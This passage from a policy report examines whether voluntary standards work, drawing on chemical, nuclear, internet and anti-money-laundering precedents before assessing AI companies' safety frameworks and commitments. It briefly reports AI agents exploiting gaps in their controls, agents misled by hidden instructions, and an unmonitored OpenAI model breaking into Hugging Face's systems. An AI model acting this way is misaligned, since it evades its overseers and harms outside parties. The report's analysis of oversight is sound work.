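Chayes and Chayes reasonably reply that a shallow agreement may lead to a more serious one. Negotiation brings officials and experts together, and states may come to see their interests differently as a result. Judging an agreement only by what it first required misses this. Downs and colleagues concede that some deep arms treaties, such as the one that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe, had no enforcement provisions, although they suspect that the decline of the Soviet Union makes these treaties look deeper than they were. If few important problems resemble a prisoner's dilemma, as they acknowledge, their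 argument loses most of its force.

Still, their point about selection seems right, and Chayes and Chayes concede part of it. They mention in a footnote that members of the international whaling convention complied fully with its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Full compliance can fail to solve the problem, so readers of a score for how well AI companies keep their promises also need to know how much those promises required.

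### Responsible Care and chemical pollution

Industry programmes allow a better test than most treaties, because researchers can compare companies that joined with similar companies that did not. The best-studied case is Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in 1989 and made a condition of membership. It had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste continually but did not specify by how much. According to King and Lenox, a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices.

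Each company assessed its own progress and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes.

King and Lenox used federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and type. Companies whose plants were dirtier than expected were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members by this measure. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the evidence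 that membership did not speed up improvement is stronger than the evidence that membership slowed it.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50%, but much of the faster progress after 1990 came from companies outside Responsible Care. In one of King and Lenox's models, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies that had not joined. Looking only at members' falling emissions would therefore overstate what Responsible Care achieved, because non-members' emissions fell too.

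One weakness of the study, which matters for any voluntary scheme, is that companies choose whether to join. If companies that find it hard to cut pollution join to get help, members will look worse than non-members even if the programme works. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining by looking at the circumstances of a company's other plants. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, for instance, might lead Dow to join, but should not directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. They also used better data on plant size than King and Lenox, who had relied partly on reported changes in production. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report that as 0.8, 8 or 80.

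Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership did not reduce pollution for a given size of plant. Some of their models showed members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rising 7–9% relative to similar plants outside the programme, enough to cancel about a year of the normal decline. The final version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants. The wider literature remains divided. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found voluntary environmental programmes quite effective and others that found them useless or worse.

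### Responsible Care and chemical accidents

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again allowing for companies' reasons for joining. It estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A different method, which matches each member's plant with similar plants outside the programme, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods find that membership reduced accidents, but the estimates are so far apart that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

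One plausible reason the programme prevented accidents but did not reduce pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A company that learns a safer procedure from another member therefore has good reason to use it, but cutting emissions costs money that a competitor may not spend. If this is right, soft law works better where companies mainly lack knowledge than where they lack a motive. An AI developer would similarly gain from learning how to stop its agents from deleting customers' files, but would gain less from delaying a release to reduce a risk that falls mostly on the public.

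### ISO 14001 and outside audits

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it prescribes procedures, not results. Unlike Responsible Care in its first decade, it offers certification by an outside auditor.

In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined more than 3,000 US facilities regulated as major sources of pollution under the Clean Air Act. Facilities certified under ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The result held when Potoski and Prakash controlled for each facility's past emissions and legal compliance record, and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification. They call the standard's sword weak because it requires outside audits but does not require the findings to be published.

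The comparison supports the idea that outside audits determine whether a code works, but does not prove it, because the two programmes also differ in other ways, including who wrote them and who joined. All the facilities that Potoski and Prakash studied were also subject to a binding air pollution law with its own inspectors. A certificate that helps a company comply with such a law may have less effect where there is no law.

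In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly argues that the more effective schemes put outside pressure on members, either from campaign groups or through the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance. Responsible Care itself began requiring independent certification of all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

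### The nuclear operators' institute

The most admired example of industry self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). US nuclear utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The standard account, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from a utility executive's remark that every operator was a hostage of every other. Another serious accident anywhere could have led the public to demand the closure of every plant, and utilities had other ways to generate electricity.

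INPO sends teams of inspectors into plants. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* describes visits of five to six weeks, every two years, to each of 66 sites. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, count more than 1,200 reviews between 1980 and 2010. At an annual meeting, INPO's president would show the chief executives every utility's score, from one (best) to five (worst), and then discuss the worst performers' problems in front of their peers. One executive told Rees this was "management by embarrassment".

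At first INPO circulated its plant reports throughout the industry. Rees found that their language was strikingly cautious because executives worried about what the reports might reveal. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner. Its chief executive, James Ellis, said that discussions became more candid, but the public could not see the reports.

Taylor and Wolak retell Rees's story of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant whose managers resisted INPO for years. Repeated inspections found serious problems, and a stern letter to the chief executive did not solve them. INPO then convened a panel of industry figures, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. The new managers carried out INPO's reforms. INPO achieved this without legal power over the plant, but the company was also under pressure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission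 (NRC), the federal safety regulator. In March 1987, the NRC had ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

An operator that ignored INPO had to consider what the NRC might do, because the NRC can close a plant and INPO cannot. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "gorilla in the closet" and report that INPO twice passed its own assessments to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

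Insurers also backed INPO. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, an article published soon after INPO's founding, describes a plan to link eligibility for insurance to compliance with INPO's inspections and recommendations. The utilities get their property insurance from a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers essentially the whole US industry, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). An operator that lost this cover would have few alternatives. Devanney, a blogger who is highly critical of the NRC, goes further, saying that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Devanney adds that the federal law on nuclear liability in effect makes operators insure one another, which gives each a direct financial interest in the others' safety.

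US nuclear plants became much more reliable. Taylor and Wolak report that the fleet produced less than 50% of its maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns also became less frequent after Three Mile Island, and the worst plants improved the most. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC also changed its oversight after the accident, larger companies took over many plants, and new pricing schemes rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. Every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so members cannot be compared with non-members, as they could for Responsible Care. Ellis, by then a former head of INPO, called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient" in a presentation.

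The conditions were also unusually favourable. In terms of the testing game, regular inspections made cheating easy to detect, and the NRC and the insurers could make it expensive. Owners expected to run their plants for decades, so they had reason to weigh the future heavily. For much of the period, regulators set the price of electricity, which limited what a utility could earn by taking risks. Taylor and Wolak warn that this last safeguard has weakened. A nuclear plant can produce a megawatt-hour for about $15, but in competitive markets the price has reached as much as $3,000 during a shortage, which could tempt an owner to keep running a reactor that should be shut down. AI developers already compete in such markets, and no regulator limits what they can earn by releasing a model a month early.

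## Writing safety standards without authority

Setting a standard takes four steps. In drafting, people agree on a text. In adoption, organisations decide to follow it. Conformity is whether they actually follow it, which someone has to check. In revision, the drafters change the text as they learn more or the technology changes. A body without legal authority can draft and revise as well as a regulator can, if it has the experts. Adoption and conformity are harder for it, because they depend on what companies want.

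### Who drafts, and how long it takes

NIST writes its own texts. Anyone can comment on them, but NIST decides what to do with the comments. Its AI Risk Management Framework appeared two years after Congress asked for it, and a later project to adapt its cybersecurity framework to AI has also been slow. *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment* (Collins, 2025) reports that NIST published a concept paper in February 2025, held a workshop in April and further meetings until the middle of the year, and released a preliminary draft in December. It planned a fuller public draft for 2026.

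NIST can also work faster. It held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and in October it published ten voluntary practices for handling them, jointly with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices draw on NIST's existing guidance for cybersecurity incidents and that a task group from NIST's consortium gave feedback. Starting from existing guidance probably saved a lot of time.

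At ISO and IEC, national standards bodies nominate experts, who draft standards in working groups, and the national bodies then vote on the drafts. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process typically takes about three years. Employers pay for most of the experts' time, which favours large companies.

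CEN and CENELEC, European standards organisations whose members are national bodies, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects to support the AI Act. The European Files lists the subjects, which include risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's plenary in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

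Civil society made up only 9% of JTC 21's members, according to a calculation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (Euronews, 2025). Recognised civil society groups can join working groups as experts and comment on drafts, but they are only observers in the technical committees (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). European Commission officials have no vote either. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that standardisation is a private activity. It said that seven of its officials follow the committee and explain the law to it but do not draft. The Commission department responsible had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts belonged to.

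The committee shares its minutes and list of participants only among the participants, according to the European Ombudsman. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The secrecy would matter less if the committee settled only technical details. Engineers are well placed to decide how to measure the accuracy of software that sorts job applications, but a standard on risk management may also settle how much risk of discrimination applicants should bear, which engineers have no special claim to decide.

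The European standards are also late, and the law has had to wait for them. In 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* described them as "long-overdue", with one draft out for public enquiry and the rest at earlier stages. The Commission then proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that standards and guidelines had to be in place first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Under the agreement that lawmakers reached in May 2026, these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, instead of August 2026 or August 2027. The full set of standards was not expected until late 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). The EU can fine companies for breaking the Act, but it could not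 make the volunteers who write the standards finish on time. It can write "common specifications" itself instead, but this requires the expertise it had hoped to get from those volunteers.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its staff and experts from member companies write technical reports and short papers on subjects such as safety frameworks and capability tests. The Forum can publish quickly because it doesn't need a vote of national bodies, and its members know things about their models that no outside committee knows. But outsiders have no vote on the result and can't see which stricter options the members rejected. The Forum's work also reaches official bodies. The slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026)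 show that its system for sharing information was on the agenda of the May workshop.

### Standards for frontier models in late 2026

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and notes that companies are unsure which to follow. Few of these standards were written for frontier models. The Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk systems, such as hiring software, while the code of practice covers general-purpose models. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that uses AI.

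NIST's ten practices of October 2026 are for organisations that train or test AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they advise developers to give agents as little access as possible, route their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and build ways to stop them quickly. They also advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls.

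The six companies that signed the White House accord will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, Business Standard reports. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that they had committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027, and to a timetable for technical controls by the end of 2026, according to the statement quoted in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). A minimum that all six accept may end up close to what the least careful of them already does. Until those standards appear, the most detailed texts on how much risk is too much are developers' own safety frameworks.

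### Why internet protocols spread

Optimists about voluntary AI standards often point to the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, cannot order anyone to use them. Anyone can join its mailing lists, and it works by what participants call "rough consensus and running code". Its protocols spread because a computer that doesn't follow them cannot exchange data with computers that do. This is the coordination game described earlier. Most of the checking also happens through ordinary use, since a faulty product fails to connect.

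Government backing helped the internet protocols, TCP/IP, early on, when the US Defense Department switched its own network to them in January 1983. Later, government backing was not enough for a competing family of protocols developed by ISO. From 1990 the US government required federal agencies to ask for the ISO protocols when buying network equipment, but TCP/IP still won because it already worked and had more users.

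Something similar has happened in AI. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. CAISI also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which aims for the "interoperable and secure adoption" of AI agents (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Companies have strong reasons of their own to make agents interoperable, but weaker reasons to make them secure, at least where the damage falls on someone else.

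Attackers can flood a website with traffic that carries forged return addresses. A network operator can stop its customers from doing this by blocking packets with false addresses before they leave its network. The IETF recommended such filtering in 1998 and made it an official best practice in 2000. But filtering protects other people's networks at the operator's expense. In a 2019 study of tests run by volunteers, Matthew Luckie and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the networks tested still let forged packets out. The IETF also wrote the protocols that everyone uses, so its drafting is unlikely to explain why fewer networks adopted the filtering recommendation.

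### The Financial Action Task Force

Controls on money laundering are a closer match for AI safety rules. They cost money, and a country that neglects them may attract business from countries that don't. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, publishes forty recommendations on fighting money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them.

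FATF starts with peer review, in which experts from other countries examine a country's laws, visit it, and rate it on each recommendation and on how well its system works in practice. A country with serious weaknesses that agrees to fix them goes on the grey list. The worst cases go on the blacklist, and FATF asks its members to take measures against them. Banks then treat business with listed countries as riskier, so they ask more questions, charge more, or stop dealing with some customers there.

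Several studies have tried to measure the effect of listing:

- Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.
- Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) used data from SWIFT, the international payments network. They found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments but sent about as many as before.
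- Julia Morse (2019) found that listing led banks to move resources away from listed countries and significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing.

However, a 2017 study of bank secrecy and capital flows by Olga Balakina and colleagues found no general fall in flows to blacklisted countries. FATF also lists countries with weak financial controls, which may have other problems that drive investors away, and statistical adjustments can only partly allow for those problems. The estimate of 7.6% of GDP is therefore quite uncertain, though listing probably has some effect and governments probably fear it.

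The effect on laws is also easier to see than the effect on crime. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of the countries it had assessed satisfactorily met its recommendations on paper, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still put them into practice poorly. A government that wants to leave the list can pass a law much faster than it can train investigators.

FATF's success also depends heavily on hard law. Banks react to its lists partly because their own regulators can punish them for handling dirty money. HSBC, for instance, agreed to pay US authorities $1.9 billion in 2012. The recommendations are soft law for governments, but the pressure on a listed country comes from banks that face binding rules at home.

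An AI standards body could copy the peer reviews and the lists fairly easily. It could list developers that never joined, as FATF has listed countries that were not members. But it would also need other businesses to put pressure on listed developers, as banks do on listed countries. Insurers and large customers might do this, but neither currently faces a heavy fine for dealing with a careless developer. Cloud companies could cut off a developer's computing power, but some of the largest are frontier developers themselves or invest in them.

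### Checking and revising

When a standard has neither reviewers like FATF's nor a built-in test like a protocol's, conformity depends on whether companies let anyone check and whether the text is precise enough to check against. NIST's October practices recommend independent external auditors but include no scheme for checking conformity. They advise developers to begin or resume a run only when their leadership is satisfied. An auditor could confirm that the leaders had signed a form, but could not tell from the text whether they should have been satisfied.

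A body without authority can revise its standards more easily because it does not have to go back to a legislature. But ISO reviews its published standards only about every five years, a long time in AI. Companies also have to adopt each revision, and adoption can be slow. In 1995, the IETF published IPv6, a new version of the internet's basic addressing protocol, because addresses were going to run out. Thirty years later, only about half of Google's users connected to Google over IPv6. Operators gained little from switching while everyone else could still use the old version. If developers settle on a poor format for reporting incidents, they may keep it for a long time for the same reason.

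### Which parts of a safety standard resemble a protocol

Vocabulary and formats are the parts of a safety standard most like a protocol. NIST's October document defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. A near miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. If an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving through hidden instructions, the document treats the action as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident. Without a shared rule on this, one developer might report fifty incidents and another five, even if the same things had happened at both. Most developers gain from using the same words as everyone else, but they still have a motive to read "significant" narrowly because that gives them fewer incidents to report.

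*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) separates standards that state a requirement from procedures for testing whether a system meets it. Standards bodies have already published several such procedures, including one from ISO and IEC for measuring how accurately a model classifies things and one from the engineering association IEEE for testing how well image recognition copes with disturbances. Companies often welcome a common test method because it saves effort and lets customers compare products.

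A protocol works best when its whole text is public, but evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities need to keep some questions secret because a developer could train a model on published ones. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST launched a testbed in 2026 that uses withheld data. Companies also have more at stake in choosing a test than in choosing a protocol if a bad result means delaying a release, so they may prefer the test their model is most likely to pass.

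Risk thresholds differ from protocols because products can work together even when their makers disagree about how much danger is acceptable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, covers 12 companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025 and quotes capability thresholds from the nine that set them. OpenAI asked whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If a new model gives a novice useful help with a known pathogen, but a rival's public model already gives the same help, the new model could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Meta's. A standards body could write a common threshold, but the company whose own threshold is most lenient would have little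 reason to adopt it.

As with filtering forged packets and reducing pollution under Responsible Care, a shared text on costly safeguards changes little for a company that knows what to do but would rather not pay, unless someone else makes the text expensive to ignore. Regulators and plaintiffs might do so for NIST's non-binding text. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, Mondaq's lawyers expect both groups to treat it as a benchmark for reasonable care.

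### Twelve standards that companies wrote for themselves

A safety framework is a standard that a developer drafts for itself. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one after the Seoul summit of 2024. They took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a company could score from 0%, if its framework did not mention the subject, to 100%. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. One researcher scored each part first, and two others reviewed all the scores.

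Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best provision any of the 12 companies had written for each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
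| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, because older industries had decades to develop these practices. The gap between 18% and 54% is harder to excuse, since at least one AI company had already written each of the better provisions.

The gap is widest in governance. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promised annual external audits of its compliance, and OpenAI's framework lets a board committee review decisions and the full board reverse them. Yet the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Good provisions exist, but other companies have not adopted them. In risk analysis, even the best provisions combined reach only 39%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could verify.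 That looks more like a drafting problem, which a standards body without authority could help with directly, though it would still have to persuade companies to accept a numerical limit that might stop a release.

Some of the frameworks also make a company's safeguards depend on what its competitors do. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. That is fair, but if several companies reason this way, one company's lower standard can lead the others to lower theirs.

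The 54% figure combines promises from different companies, and no single company has shown that it could keep them all. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as frontier companies. Such a company may find it easier to promise strict measures for dangerous models because it is less likely to build one soon.

The ranking also depends on SaferAI's judgement about what a framework should contain. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20% because it also counted things other than the frameworks. Several companies have since revised their frameworks, so the individual scores are better evidence about 2025 than about late 2026.

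None of these scores measures conduct, so a careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one that publishes little. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations and then released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. The scores also record only whether a framework contains a given provision, not how good the provision is, so a company could get credit for capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

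## Whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments

A company can break a voluntary commitment outright, for example by promising outside tests and then releasing a model without any. It can also make a promise so vague that nobody can tell whether it has kept it, or rewrite a promise before keeping it becomes burdensome. Evidence of rewriting is the easiest to collect, because anyone can compare two versions of a public document. Whether a company did what it promised is harder to check, because outsiders mostly depend on what it chooses to publish.

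### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the commitments' wording. The commitment to protect model weights, for instance, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed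 on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 53% |
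| Test models for dangerous behaviour, internally and externally | 35% |
| Support work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two averages for the commitment on model weights because it lists Palantir, a data analysis company, at 0% in one place and 100% in another. Either way, this commitment had the lowest average of the eight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 67% on it, and most companies scored 0%.

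The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest overall scores, averaging 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The first seven signatories also scored higher than the eight that joined in September 2023, at 69% versus 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the earlier signatories' businesses better. Some of the later signatories barely develop models, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them.

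### Why a zero does not prove a breach

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public document sufficient to show that the company had kept its promise. But only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well without disclosing how, since the details could help a thief. The low score on model weights is therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security.

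The need for secrecy does not excuse every score of zero. Each of the three points on model weights went to at least one company, so companies can evidently disclose something about their security without giving much away. Rewards for reporting flaws work only if outsiders know about them, so for the eight companies that scored zero on that commitment, the lack of public evidence is fairly good evidence that they did little.

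Some of the scores are probably too generous. Eight companies got full scores for marking AI-generated content because they make no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. All 16 got a point for joining a safety forum because they belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against the commitment.

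The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Unlike the research on Responsible Care, it did not compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. It has no scores from before July 2023 either. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which it would want to do anyway to sell them. OpenAI's 83% could therefore reflect a large change in its conduct or hardly any. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment, which could help distinguish new measures from old ones.

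### The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that is much easier to check. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined shortly before the French summit, bringing the number of signatories to 20 (MLex, 2025).

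Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. In the December 2025 version of the list, six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts the same twelve in September 2026, so no other signatory seems to have joined them by then.

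The frameworks' publication dates also help show what the promise changed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the promise can't have caused those. But by Zhu's dates, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs between 3 and 10 February 2025, and the French summit opened on 10 February. That cluster is hard to explain without the deadline. Governments got several companies to write and publish frameworks they had not published before, with no penalty for refusing. The deadline had less effect on quality. xAI met it with a draft and did not publish a final version until August.

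### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Companies have not become more open overall since they started publishing frameworks. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators covering the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues.

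Some of that fall comes from changes in the index, which in 2025 used new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The ranking is more informative than the averages. IBM came first with 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14, and the five Frontier Model Forum members in the index ranked in the middle. Yet IBM had published no framework for severe risks, and Wang and colleagues gave it only 53%. A company can evidently be open about its training data and say little about catastrophic risk, or the other way round, so one transparency score is a poor guide to whether it keeps a particular promise.

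### Promises too vague to check

In one of the White House commitments, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing privacy and protecting children. The commitment does not say what would count as enough, so Wang and colleagues had to write their own tests to score it. For the part about trust and safety teams, they required a company to identify such a team and show that it has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, but under another reasonable test, ten companies or none might have passed.

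Vague wording also lets companies judge themselves leniently. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit only for sharing information beyond what they had made public. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting software flaws, but did not specify that they covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues seem right about both, but nobody has the authority to settle such disagreements.

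The Seoul text is better on this point because it states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but each company writes its own thresholds. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject them. As with NIST's October practices, an outsider could check the procedure but not whether the safeguards were sufficient. The White House accord of September 2026 is looser still, at only 308 words according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

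A company may still act on a loosely worded threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework, for cyberattacks. It paused work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level, and said that the model needed stronger safeguards. No law required OpenAI to do this, and the pause had a downside.

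However, a company can apply its thresholds and still miss a serious risk. Constantin reports that in another OpenAI test that summer, an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. California's attorney general has since alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

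### How often companies rewrite their frameworks

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks that was still available. Seven companies had published more than one version. For these, Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, including those that first appeared in the later version.

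Each commitment in the earlier version could survive unchanged, become stronger, become weaker, disappear or move to another document. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strongly it binds the company, such as "will" becoming "may"
- what the company discloses
- what follows from a given result

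If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weaker.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Meta wrote in its change log that the measure for a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu counted that change as announced. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Zhu counted this change as partly announced because Microsoft mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence" in its change log, without saying that the discussions would be less frequent. Zhu counted a change as silent if the company's account did not mention it.

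Eight of the 12 revisions came with the company's account of what had changed. Together, these eight contained 392 material changes: 140 announced, 134 partly announced and 118 silent. On a strict reading, which counts partly announced changes as unidentified, the companies failed to identify 252 of the 392 changes (64%). On a lenient reading, which counts only silent changes as unidentified, they failed to identify 118 (30%).

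| Revision | Weaker, removed or moved | Stronger | New | Not identified, strict | Not identified, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
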